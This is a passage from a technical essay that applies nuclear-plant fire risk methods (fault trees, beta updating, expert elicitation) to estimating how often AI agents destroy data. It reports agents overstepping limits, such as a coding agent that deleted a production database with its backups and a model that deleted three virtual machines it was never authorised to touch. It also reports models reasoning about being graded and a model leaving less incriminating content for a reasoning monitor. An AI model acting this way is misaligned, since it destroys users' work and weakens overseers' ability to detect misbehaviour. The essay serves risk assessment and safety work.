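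Their example is a tree for three safety relief valves. At the top, an AND gate joins two conditions: a fire damages the valves' cables, and at least one valve opens. Under the second condition is an OR gate with one basic event for each valve, and each of these has a probability of 0.4. Given the fire and treating the valves as independent, the probability that at least one opens is

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.784

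Adding the three probabilities would give 1.2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Adding worked for the invented cooling system because it is a good approximation when the probabilities are small, but a spurious operation is often quite likely once the cable has burned. The choice of gate depends on what it takes to cause the harm. If the plant could cope with two open valves but not three, the OR gate would become an AND gate.

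A second version of the tree also requires a valve to stay open for more than 15 minutes. Each valve has its own AND gate, which joins "valve opens", at 0.4, to an event with a probability of 0.022. That event is labelled "spurious operation clears in 15 minutes", but 0.022 is the probability that it does not clear. Each valve contributes 0.4 × 0.022 = 0.0088, and the probability that at least one stays open that long is about 0.026. Changing 0.022 to 0.978 to match the label would make the result about thirty times too high.

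A fault tree can understate the probability of harm when one fault causes several events. Suppose the harm requires two valves to open, and a single hot short with probability 0.4 would open both. If the tree has a separate event for each valve, it gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 instead of 0.4. NRC and EPRI recommend using the same event name for both valves. The software then counts the hot short once, and the cut set shrinks from two events to one. If the valves have separate wires inside one cable, the shared event is the damage to the cable. Each valve then keeps its own hot short event, though the two hot shorts may not be independent.

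The new events can also contradict the old ones. A damaged cable may open a valve or prevent it from opening, but it cannot do both in the same scenario. If the spurious opening has a probability of 0.4, NRC and EPRI allow at most 0.6 for the failure to open. The analyst has to remove any cut set that contains both events.

Adding new events to the existing fault trees is sometimes not enough, because a spurious operation can start a sequence that the model never contained. For instance, pumps may start by mistake and force water into a reactor that is already full. If the relief valves are shut, the rising pressure opens the safety valves, which may then stick open and let coolant escape. The Nuclear Energy Institute notes that a precaution can lead to the same outcome, because operators who shut off a relief valve to keep it from opening spuriously leave the safety valves to handle any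 rise in pressure. Agents could pose a similar problem. If a company revokes an agent's credentials while the agent is halfway through moving a database, it may stop a deletion but may also leave half the records in each place.

### An inventory for an agent

An analyst building such a tree for an agent can replace the equipment list and drawings with three lists: the tools the agent can use, the credentials it can get hold of, and the objects it could damage, such as databases, backups, alarms and user accounts. The analyst then combines these into entries such as "the storage tool, with the deployment token, can delete the customer database".

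The agent's configuration file is a poor guide to what belongs on these lists. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that have more tools than their purpose requires and that inherit credentials and network access from the computer they run on. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures by coding agents, found that failures increased as tasks required more write access. Bug fixing led to 77 destructive operations and setup or configuration work to 65, though these counts don't show how often each kind of task goes wrong. Agents that were stuck also leaked sensitive data while searching logs and environment variables (the settings a computer passes to its programs), so the credential list has to cover those places too.

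Something like a walkdown would help. An engineer could log in with the agent's account, search every file it can read for tokens, and check what each token gives access to, without changing anything. At PocketOS, this would probably have revealed the domain token and its account-wide access.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible model for the drawings. It represents an agent's decisions, tools and observations as a connected graph. An auditor who suspects misuse of a tool starts at that tool, traces back to whatever prompted its use, and then traces forward to see what changed. People reviewing an agent could use a similar graph, drawn before anything has gone wrong, as the expert panel uses a piping drawing.

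The set of failure modes in *AgentDoG2* (2026) is the closest to a generic list. It includes destructive changes to files, agents that expand their own permissions, and chains of tool calls that together produce an unauthorized result. The definitions all refer to observable actions and outputs rather than motives, which suits a fault tree well because deleting a database does the same damage whatever the agent intended. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) instead classifies harms by root cause, so a permission escalation can count as an attack or as a mistake. Observable actions make good basic events, and root causes help in choosing the triggering conditions.

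### Finding the harmful pairs

*From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes in general terms how operations that are each safe alone can be catastrophic in a particular sequence. No list of specific harmful pairs for agents seems to exist, so an analyst has to start from the functions that must keep working, as the plant panels do. The table gives some invented examples.

| Function to protect | Harmful pair | Why one action alone is survivable |
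|---|---|---|
| Keeping data recoverable | Delete the live data and delete its backup | Either copy can replace the other |
| Noticing faults | Silence an alarm and deploy a faulty program | The alarm exposes the fault, and silence does no harm while everything works |
| Having time to react | Shorten the period for which deleted data remain recoverable and delete the data | The owner normally has time to notice and restore them |
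| Keeping people in control | Remove the administrators' access and start a job that overwrites records | Administrators can stop the job, or regain access if nothing urgent is happening |

Plant engineers reread old analyses to find harmful combinations, and this also works for AI agents. Whenever a company has accepted the risk of an action because "we could restore it from backup" or "monitoring would catch that", analysts can pair that action with one that deletes the backup or disables the monitoring.

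Working from functions makes the list much shorter. Suppose that 3 of the agent's 50 actions can deploy a faulty program and 4 others can silence the relevant alarm. Then only 12 of the 1,225 possible pairs need to be examined. If two of the four silencing actions need a credential that the agent cannot get, the agent can carry out only six of those pairs. The other six stay on the list, with the missing credential recorded as the reason for accepting them, because an administrator could grant it the next day.

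The agent's reach corresponds to the fire area. Two actions form a pair only if the same agent, or several agents affected by the same triggering condition, can carry out both.

An analyst can also borrow the practice of setting probabilities to 1 and assume that the agent issues every harmful command its permissions allow. The cut sets then show what else has to fail before the harm occurs. If a cut set contains only agent commands, only the agent's own behaviour prevents the harm.

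At PocketOS, one request deleted both the production database and the customer's own backups. The tree should therefore show that request as the same event under both losses, just as it does for a hot short that opens two valves. This makes clear that a single command can cause what would otherwise be listed as a pair of failures. Only the disaster backups that Railway kept at another site remained as a separate safeguard. When two deletions need separate requests but use the same token, the shared event is the agent obtaining that token, and each request keeps its own event beneath it.

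Once the list is ready, analysts add the new events to the tree next to the existing failures. "Agent deletes the backup" goes under the same OR gate as "backup job fails to run", because either one leaves the company without a copy. The deletion event counts only when a triggering condition is present and the agent has a permission path to the backup.

### Can the list ever be complete?

The objection from Wisakanto and colleagues applies to these lists too: an AI system may fail in ways that nobody thought to include.

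The fault tree can leave out an agent's reasons for deleting a database, though the objection is right that nobody could list them all. The agent might have misread a name, wanted to free up space, followed an instruction hidden in a web page or believed it was in a test. In every case, the database disappears only if the system that stores it accepts a request to remove it, and that system's documentation normally lists which requests can do this and which permissions they need. An event such as "the storage system accepts a delete request from the agent" therefore covers every reason, including those nobody has imagined. New reasons may change the probability of the event, possibly by a lot, but they don't change the structure of the tree.

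This reply works best for an agent with a few narrow tools. If a customer service agent can only read orders and issue refunds of up to $50, an analyst can list everything it can change. Even then, one permission can cover many actions. An agent that can update customer records can blank every one of them without using a delete function, so the analyst should assume the worst effect that each permission allows.

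The reply fails when an agent can write and run code. The inventory lists "Run a command" as one item, but that item covers everything the account can do. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 files used a script it had written. An analyst can partly address this by listing objects instead of commands, with one event for each thing the agent's code could destroy. This requires knowing exactly what the account can reach, and in that incident the junctions made its reach look different from what it was.

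It also fails when an agent can obtain new credentials, because an inventory that was accurate when the agent started may be wrong an hour later. Searching for stray tokens beforehand helps, and so does keeping credentials on a separate system that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The analyst can put the remaining risk in the tree as an event such as "agent obtains a credential outside the inventory", but can't say what belongs beneath it. The cautious assumption is that the new credential gives access to everything its issuer controls.

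Nuclear lists have also had gaps, such as the ground fault equivalent hot short, and the industry responded by continuing to add to them. Plants used to send new combinations to the Nuclear Energy Institute and the reactor owners' groups for the generic list. The institute has since closed that list to changes, and plants now share new scenarios with one another as reports of operating experience. AI companies could share harmful pairs in the same way. This would probably help with mistakes, which tend to recur in similar form, but it would help less with cases where an agent knowingly oversteps its authority. For a coding agent with a command line and open internet access, the fault tree's total omits every path that nobody listed, so it is only a lower bound on the risk even if the probabilities are accurate.

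## Estimating how likely one harmful action is and how long it lasts

Between 2002 and 2012, researchers in three test programmes burned control cables and recorded how often the damage caused the connected equipment to operate. These tests supply most of the evidence on the probability of a single spurious operation. Developers have begun to run comparable tests on AI agents, and a few of these give rates for destructive actions.

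### What the cable fires showed

EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute reported the first programme in 2002. It covered alternating-current (AC) control circuits in 18 configurations. The NRC followed in 2008 with CAROLFIRE, also on AC circuits, and in 2012 with DESIREE-Fire, mainly on direct-current (DC) circuits. Duke Energy, a US power company, tested armoured cables in 2006 and shared the results in confidence.

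The experimenters exposed control cables to flames or radiant heat until the insulation failed. In the AC tests, the cable was connected to a stand-in for the starter of a motor-operated valve, and they recorded whether the starter received power and for how long. DESIREE-Fire used five types of circuit, including a real circuit breaker.

Hot shorts within a single cable were common. Hot shorts between cables almost never caused equipment to operate, although the experimenters arranged some tests to encourage them. The one exception NRC and EPRI mention came from the 2002 tests, in an unusual arrangement where single wires surrounded a larger cable.

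Even a simple count of these events takes care. For the circuit breaker, NRC and EPRI give 29 spurious operations in 36 cases, or 81%. The 36 cases come from only 18 tests, because an analyst used the recorded timings to work out what the breaker would have done in each test if it had started in the opposite position, and counted both versions. The breaker actually changed position in 13 of the 18 tests, or 72%.

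In the AC tests, the stand-in circuit did not represent whether the valve started open or shut, so a signal to close counted as a spurious operation even though it would do nothing to a valve that was already shut. Analysts later had to examine the "open" and "close" wires separately.

The tests probably overstate how likely a spurious operation is in a real plant. Many of them used a wiring pattern that caused spurious operations about 28% more often than the average of three other patterns. They also left spare wires unconnected. Plants commonly earth these wires, which in a grounded circuit makes a fuse more likely to blow before the valve moves. The specialists who worked with the data lowered their estimates to account for the wiring pattern, and most lowered them by a further 10 to 20% for the spare wires.

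### The beta distribution

A single figure such as 0.42 does not show whether it rests on ten tests or ten thousand. NRC and EPRI therefore express each probability as a beta distribution, which spreads belief over all the values from 0 to 1. Its density at a probability *p* is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The two parameters, *a* and *b*, are positive numbers. The mean is a / (a + b), and the distribution gets narrower as a + b grows. *a* is roughly the number of trials in which the event happened, and *b* the number in which it did not.

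The table gives the 2014 results for a solenoid valve with thermoset cable and a grounded AC supply. In this "single-break" circuit, one side of the valve's coil is always connected to the supply, so one hot short on the other side is enough to operate the valve. A panel of specialists produced these distributions from the test data and their own judgement.

| Route of the hot short | a | b | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
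|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the cable | 8.54 | 11.74 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Between cables | 0.36 | 35.25 | 0.0000046 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Either | 8.79 | 11.81 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

All these probabilities assume that the fire has damaged the cable. If one fire in ten damages the cable, a hot short within the cable opens the valve in about 4% of fires.

The distribution for hot shorts within the cable is about as wide as expected from 20 trials. The distribution for hot shorts between cables is extremely lopsided. Its 95th percentile is more than 9,000 times its 5th, and its median is only about 0.003, so its mean depends heavily on the small chance that the true value is fairly high. This uncertainty hardly matters for this valve, because including hot shorts between cables raises the total only from 0.42 to 0.43. It would matter if the valve's own cable contained no live wire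 and a neighbouring cable were the only possible source of power.

The figures also depend heavily on the circuit. For a solenoid valve with armoured cable, the mean is 0.047 with a grounded AC supply and 0.86 with an ungrounded DC supply. An analyst who knew only that the cable was armoured could be wrong by a factor of 18.

### Updating the estimate

The beta distribution is convenient because new test results are easy to add. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing it exactly *x* times is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying this by the beta density just adds the exponents, so

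Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

Suppose a plant burns ten more cables of the type in the table as a test, and seven of them open the valve through a hot short within the cable. The distribution changes from Beta(8.54, 11.74) to Beta(15.54, 14.74), and its mean rises from 0.42 to 0.51. The plant should add only new tests, because the 2014 distribution already reflects the old ones.

The rule also shows why counting each breaker test twice was risky. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a common starting point when little is known. Adding 13 events in 18 trials gives Beta(13.5, 5.5), with a mean of 0.71. Adding 29 events in 36 trials gives Beta(29.5, 7.5), with a mean of 0.80 and a spread about a third narrower, as if the tests had burned twice as many cables.

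The update works even when the event never happens. If an agent completes 500 trials without deleting anything it shouldn't, the Jeffreys prior becomes Beta(0.5, 500.5). The mean is 0.001 and the 95th percentile is 0.0038, so the true rate could still plausibly be one in 300. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely, gives a mean of 0.002 and a 95th percentile of 0.006. The choice of prior matters a good deal when there are no events, so analysts should state which one they used.

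Ruling out rare events takes many more trials. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, bringing the 95th percentile down to one in 10,000 would take about 19,000 trials without a single event. That many fire tests on cables would be prohibitively expensive. With agents it is feasible if the trials are cheap and automatic, but much harder if each trial needs a realistic company for the agent to damage.

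### How long a spurious operation lasts

A relief valve that opens for 30 seconds may do no harm, while one that stays open for an hour may drain the reactor. Analysts therefore also need the probability that a spurious operation lasts at least a certain time. NRC and EPRI use a Weibull curve for this, a flexible curve that engineers often use for times to failure. In its usual form,

P(lasts at least t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

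where *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. A curve like this keeps falling towards zero, so on its own it implies that every fault eventually clears.

The tests gave reasons to doubt that. Several DC hot shorts were still present when the experimenters ended the test. No test examined what happens when firefighters put out a fire after the first cables have failed. Some insulation might be gone by then while the fuses were still intact, and nothing would end the fault. NRC and EPRI therefore set a lower limit on the probability, called a floor value, to represent the chance that the spurious operation never clears by itself.

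An invented curve with *s* = 2 minutes, *k* = 0.8 and a floor of 0.01 illustrates the effect. The probability of lasting at least five minutes is 0.125. At 15 minutes the Weibull curve gives 0.007, so the floor of 0.01 applies instead. At an hour the Weibull curve would give about one in four million, 40,000 times lower than the floor. For long durations the result therefore depends entirely on the floor.

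AC and DC circuits share one Weibull curve, but each type has its own floor. The specialists stretched the time scale to allow for differences between tests and plants, and added uncertainty bounds. The curve's weak point is that the specialists excluded some very short or very long tests to combine data from different kinds of fire. The project's own reviewers recommended against excluding data on purely statistical grounds. The floor restores the long durations, but the reviewers thought the early part of the curve might still understate the uncertainty.

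In some cases, an analyst cannot assume that the fault will clear. *Fire Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods Enhancements*, by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI, restates several of these cases from the 2010 interim guidance. The duration curve does not apply if a short to ground caused the spurious operation, or if the equipment would stay in its new position after the hot short ended. If the ground fault is on an auxiliary circuit, the analyst must show that the equipment would recover before applying the curve. The interim guidance also excluded all DC circuits for lack of data, but the 2014 study later supplied a curve for them.

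Motor-operated valves show why the second exclusion is needed. They stop wherever they are when they lose power, perhaps half open, whereas solenoid valves spring back. A hot short can also bypass the switches that stop the motor at the end of the valve's travel, and the motor may then damage the valve permanently. That damage lasts until someone replaces the valve, even if the electrical fault lasts less than a minute.

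### Undoing an agent's action, or stopping it in time

An analyst could draw a similar curve for an agent, showing the probability that the damage is still there after a given time. A company that deletes its customer database by mistake might restore it within an hour from a recent backup, or within a few days from an older copy and payment records. The curve's floor would be the probability that the data are never recovered.

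A company could collect the data through monthly rehearsals, in which it deletes a test database, asks staff to restore it and records how long they take. It could use the failed attempts to help estimate the floor. If 24 rehearsals all succeeded, the mean failure probability under the Jeffreys prior would still be 0.02, before accounting for differences between rehearsals and real emergencies.

The analyst should also have rules for when to assume no recovery:

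- The request that deletes the data also deletes the copy that would restore it.
- The undo period does not apply to the route the agent uses, as at PocketOS.
- Nobody has ever restored anything from the copy.

A monitor or a person might also stop the agent before it finishes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a system that watches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for signs such as destructive changes nobody requested, and can pause or end the activity. How much this helps depends on how the damage unfolds over time. The script that followed the Windows junctions ran for 103 seconds. If it worked at a steady pace, a monitor that stopped it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of the files, but a person who read an alert after two minutes would have been too late to save any.

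At PocketOS, nobody could interrupt the deletion once the hosting company had accepted the agent's single request. For actions like this, an analyst should give credit only to safeguards that work before the request runs, such as a required confirmation, or afterwards, such as a delay before the deletion becomes permanent.

### Choosing the trials

To use the update rule for an agent, the analyst has to decide what counts as a trial. In the cable tests, a trial was a fire-damaged cable. For an agent, it is a run in which the triggering condition is present and the agent has permission to do the damage. An event occurs when the agent issues the destructive command, even if a safeguard blocks it, because the chain has a separate factor for safeguards.

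Analysts can easily use the wrong denominator. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks, 200 of them involve two folders with confusingly similar names, and the agent deletes the wrong folder in six of those 200. The probability of deleting the wrong folder, given confusing names, is 6 / 200 = 0.03. The rate over all tasks is 6 / 10,000 = 0.0006, which already includes the 0.02 probability that a task has confusing names. Multiplying 0.0006 by 0.02 would count that probability twice and give a result 50 times too low.

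Some deletions change nothing that matters, just as a closing signal changes nothing when the valve is already shut. If an agent deletes an empty temporary folder without permission, a model of data loss should not count this as an event, but a model of agents exceeding their authority should.

Repeated runs of the same scenario also provide less evidence than the total number of runs suggests. Running an agent 50 times on each of ten scenarios gives 500 runs but only ten scenarios. If the agent deletes the wrong thing in every run of one scenario and never in the others, 50 events in 500 runs is an accurate score for that test but poor evidence about an eleventh scenario, and the beta distribution based on those counts would be much too narrow. It is usually better to run more scenarios fewer times each.

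### Rates that developers have measured

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models released in July, reports a test of this kind. The testers put a user's changes into the files an agent was working on and checked whether the agent overwrote them while doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, scored 0.83 for avoiding this, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote the user's changes about 17% of the time when there was a conflict.

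That is a conditional probability with a clear triggering condition: the workspace contains changes the agent did not make. But OpenAI does not give the number of trials with the scores, so an analyst cannot turn them into beta distributions. The difference between 0.83 and 0.88 could easily be chance with 100 runs per model, but probably not with 1,000.

An agent can also avoid overwriting anything by achieving very little. Sol and GPT-5.5 both got 0.44 on a second score, which requires the agent to complete the task correctly and leave the user's changes alone. A company that needs the work done would want to know how often the agent overwrites files in runs where it completes the task correctly, but this cannot be worked out from the two scores.

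The same system card describes a different kind of test, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. The researchers took records of real coding work inside the company, cut each one off partway and let a model continue from there. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor rated the severity of the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the absolute rates low but does not state them. Even a published level 3 rate would not show how often models delete data, because the level also includes disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data.

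One incident from OpenAI's internal use is more helpful than the comparison. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It ended processes still running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. An experimenter could easily test for this by asking an agent to delete machines that don't exist, with similar ones nearby, and counting how often it chooses those instead.

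OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives rates for destructive actions. The testers placed models in simulated workplaces with email, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. The testers ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must ask the user before acting. The table shows the results for two of the categories.

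| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, no policy | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, with policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The policy seems to greatly reduce destructive actions, and users get the version with the policy by default. But the zeros should not be entered in a fault tree as zeros, because the table has no trial counts and 0.0% could be a rounded rate of one event in a little over 2,000 trials. Astra disrupted no services without the policy, but it did so in 0.3% of cases with it. It seems more likely that the first zero was partly luck than that a policy meant to make the model more careful had the opposite effect. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI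 added a warning that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Sol's rate of destructive actions was about 17% when a user's changes were in the way and 2.9% in the simulated workplaces. The figures apply to different triggering conditions, much as the armoured cable had different probabilities with different power supplies. Sol therefore has no single rate that an analyst could look up.

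In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much circumstances affect whether an agent acts unsafely. They built 1,249 test items from 157 records of agents at work, with each item stopping at a point where the next action could be dangerous. The model under test writes that action, and a panel of AI judges decides whether it is safe. The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of cases when the user's request could be carried out safely, and in 27 to 40% when it could not. General-purpose models with publicly available weights acted unsafely much more often, in 12 to 21% and 58 to 83% of cases respectively.

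"Unsafe" here includes leaks and other harms as well as destruction, so these rates are too broad for a fault tree about deleted data. They do suggest a triggering condition an analyst might otherwise miss: a request that cannot be fulfilled without harm.

Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time, such as whether the action was reversible or how many people it affected. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. This change may come from the ratings rather than the agents' behaviour, because the judges rated actions in context and could rate the same command worse only because nobody would check it. If that explains most of the change, agents send bad commands at about the same rate with or without review, and an analyst can estimate the command rate and the effect of review separately,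 then multiply them. If agents became more or less careful without review, the analyst needs a separate command rate for each case.

### From test to deployment

The cable tests differed from real plants in their wiring and spare conductors, but specialists could at least estimate the effect of those differences. For agents, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's check of its deployment simulation for ChatGPT, which compared the rates of various misbehaviours in simulated and actual use of GPT-5.5. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and some errors were too large to be due to chance. That is accurate enough for many risk assessments, whose uncertainties are often a factor of ten. But a model seldom has the chance to delete a database in a ChatGPT conversation. For the coding simulation, OpenAI reports a weaker check, in which an AI judge tried to pick the real record from a pair containing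 one real and one simulated record. The judge chose the simulated record 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

An agent may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. OpenAI found that Sol sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded, especially on impossible coding tasks, and did so more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests. Sol hardly ever did this in the deployment simulation, which is a good reason to prefer tests built from real work. Noticing the test could bias the estimate in either direction. A model might avoid deleting files because it expects a grader to object, so that the test understates the risk, or delete them carelessly because it believes they are fake, so that the test overstates it. A cable specialist could lower an estimate by 10 or 20%, but an analyst here does not know whether to raise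 or lower it and should use a wider distribution.

The monitor that labels the results can also miss misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The monitor labelled the results by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the decrease in flags may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. For deletions, checking whether the files still exist would be safer than relying on the written reasoning.

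Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, but collections such as METR's give *x* but not *n*. Hosting companies could estimate both. Railway, for example, could use its 48-hour delay to count how many deletions agents request and how many of those customers cancel. The ratio would be a rate from real use, though a rough one, because some customers would cancel after changing their minds and others would notice a bad deletion too late.

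Even a good estimate may soon be out of date, because AI models change faster than the cables in a plant. The probabilities from the 2002 cable tests stayed in use until the 2014 study replaced them, and the cables changed little in between. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, introduced a new version of Sol for ChatGPT while Codex, the company's coding tool, kept using the July version. For a time, two different models had the same name, and a rate measured on one might not hold for the other. GPT-6 Astra followed within a month of the August update.

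An analyst can still use the old model's results by shrinking both parameters of the old distribution before adding new trials, which keeps the mean but treats the evidence as weaker. Suppose the old model deleted the wrong files in 3 of 100 trials, which gives Beta(3.5, 97.5), and the new model does so in 0 of 100. With the old evidence at full weight, the new mean is 0.017. With the old parameters cut to a fifth, it is 0.006. If the new model instead failed in 10 of 100 trials, full weight would give 0.067 and one-fifth weight 0.089. The right weight depends on how similar the two models are, and no formula determines it. The newer model is not always safer. For example, Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 for leaving users' changes alone.

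## Asking experts for the probabilities that tests cannot supply

Burning cables and counting how often valves open gives a probability for the test circuit. Someone still has to judge how a real plant differs from the test and what to assume about untested circuits. The nuclear industry has twice asked panels of specialists to do this through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and their uncertainty from experts.

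### The 2002 panel

EPRI held the first elicitation soon after its cable tests. *Spurious Actuation of Electrical Circuits Due to Cable Fires* (Budnitz, 2002) reports that ten panelists considered how likely a fire of a given temperature and duration is to damage a cable, and how likely that damage is to make a device operate.

The panelists came from industry, the NRC and its contractors, consulting firms and universities, but they had to answer as individuals, not as representatives of those groups. Each answered separately, and the report includes seven of their written evaluations. Budnitz then combined their views as "technical integrator" and took sole responsibility for the result, which he describes as a mix of the panelists' input and his own reading of the evidence. Nobody can therefore recalculate the final numbers from the panelists' answers, and another integrator could have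 reached different numbers from the same evaluations.

### How the 2012 to 2013 panel worked

The NRC and EPRI repeated the exercise when they had more test data. Both panels adapted a procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee had designed for estimating earthquake hazards at nuclear sites. The second panel had ten experts, five from the NRC and national laboratories and five from industry. It met five times between January 2012 and May 2013.

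Four of the ten panel members, called proponents, estimated the probabilities and defended their methods. A separate team of four integrators combined the estimates. Two of the integrators were panel members, one from each side, and the other two worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Three more panel members attended the workshops as peer reviewers. The tenth panel member explained the test data, with help from two of the proponents. Those two had to say which role they were speaking in.

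With the roles divided this way, the integrators had no estimates of their own to defend. Explaining the data and arguing about it were less well separated, since two proponents did both. The field is also small. Two of the ten experts had sat on the 2002 panel, and a third had been one of its peer reviewers.

The experts first trained to express their knowledge as probabilities. The training covered coherence (the probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1), calibration (events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten) and common biases. They spent one workshop on the test data and its limitations. In the next, the proponents debated how to interpret the data.

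Each proponent then gave three numbers for each type of circuit. The first was the median, the value that the true probability is equally likely to be above or below. The proponent then split the range on each side of the median in the same way to get the lower and upper quartiles. Someone who gives a median of 0.6 and quartiles of 0.5 and 0.7 thinks there is an even chance that the true value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Some proponents gave the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the quartiles, and some gave all five numbers.

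The integrators turned these numbers into beta distributions. Three numbers rarely lie exactly on a beta curve, so the integrators fitted a curve to every non-empty subset of the numbers, which gave seven curves for three numbers and 31 for five. They sent the curves back to the proponent, who picked the one closest to their own opinion. This feedback is worth copying, because few people can tell from a beta distribution's parameters whether it matches their opinion.

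At the last workshop, the integrators presented preliminary results to the whole panel and to members of the earlier electrical panel. They adjusted their methods afterwards.

### Pooling the answers

To combine the proponents' distributions, the integrators used a linear opinion pool, which is a weighted average:

f(p) = w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p)

Here *f₁* to *fₙ* are the experts' distributions for the probability *p*, and the weights *w₁* to *wₙ* add up to 1. The pooled mean is the weighted average of the experts' means.

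The circuit breaker is the simplest case, because only two proponents answered. With equal weights, their means of 0.32 and 0.48 pool to 0.40. The breaker operated spuriously in 29 of the 36 test cases (81%), but in 13 of those a second hot short sent it back, so it finished in the wrong position in only 16 (44%). The pooled mean is well below 81% partly because one of the proponents was estimating how often the breaker ends up in the wrong position.

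All four proponents answered for the solenoid-valve circuit in the next table, one of the cases that NRC and EPRI use to illustrate the method. The sum of *a* and *b* shows roughly how many trials each distribution is worth. (The parameters are rounded, so they do not reproduce every mean exactly.)

| | a | b | a + b | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent 1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 0.57 |
| Proponent 2 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 0.68 |
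| Proponent 3 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| Proponent 4 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 0.72 |
| Pooled result | 4.6 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 0.64 |

The pooled distribution is equivalent to about seven trials. Three of the four proponents' own distributions are equivalent to more. This is reasonable, because the proponents had all studied the same fires. Adding their parameters together, as an analyst would add new test results, would give Beta(21.7, 12.5), which is equivalent to about 34 trials but counts the same evidence four times.

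Experts can agree on a mean and still differ greatly in how sure they are. In another solenoid-valve case, the proponents' means were all between 0.0005 and 0.0014, but one proponent's distribution expressed as much certainty as about 250 trials would give, and another's as much as about 8,700. The second proponent's certainty must have come mostly from engineering arguments, because tests have burned far fewer cables than that.

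An average of the experts' curves can have several peaks. The integrators attributed these to the small number of experts and smoothed them by fitting one beta distribution to the average. A single beta distribution is also easier to enter into risk software. The smoothing does little harm when the experts nearly agree. But if two experts say 0.1 and two say 0.9, the pooled mean is 0.5, which none of them believes. Anyone using a pooled number should therefore be able to look up the individual answers.

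### A community's views, not a consensus

The panel's stated aim was "a representation of the informed scientific community's view", and its members did not have to agree. "Informed" here means having had the same data and discussions as the panel. The integrators had to estimate the range of opinions that a larger group of specialists would hold under those conditions.

A consensus can be narrower than the opinions behind it. Four experts might settle on "about 0.6" after a long meeting because the one who believed 0.4 got tired of arguing. The community approach keeps that expert's 0.4 in the distribution, which widens it. The drawback is that the result also describes the opinions of people who were neither present nor surveyed. For the circuit breaker, two proponents represented the whole community.

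The proponents' estimates had many gaps. All four estimated the basic solenoid-valve circuits, though some skipped individual cases. Only three estimated motor-operated valves. Three estimated duration, but the integrators discarded one of these estimates because it was for how long the hot short lasts, not how long the equipment misoperates. No proponent had prepared an estimate for motor-operated valves that need two hot shorts to misoperate. Panel members raised that case at the last workshop, and the integrators later derived its probabilities from the solenoid-valve results.

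The integrators gave the proponents equal weights except in four cases, all solenoid-valve circuits. Unequal weights are a sensible way to reduce the influence of a poorly supported answer, but they also let the integrators' own opinions affect the result, which the division of roles was supposed to prevent. A panel can limit this by agreeing on the grounds for changing a weight before anyone sees the answers.

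The peer reviewers warned that the early part of the duration curve may understate the uncertainty. Their warning applies to elicitation in general, because experts who all work within one model can't express their doubts about that model. Here, the proponents could adjust the curve and its uncertainty bounds, but only after the integrators had chosen the type of curve and the data behind it.

### The NRC's newer advice

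NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (November 2024) recommends expert judgement when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is very uncertain or too complex to model accurately. The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, which roughly means the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and the extremes. Jing Xing, one of the guidance's two authors, had earlier been a peer reviewer on the cable panel.

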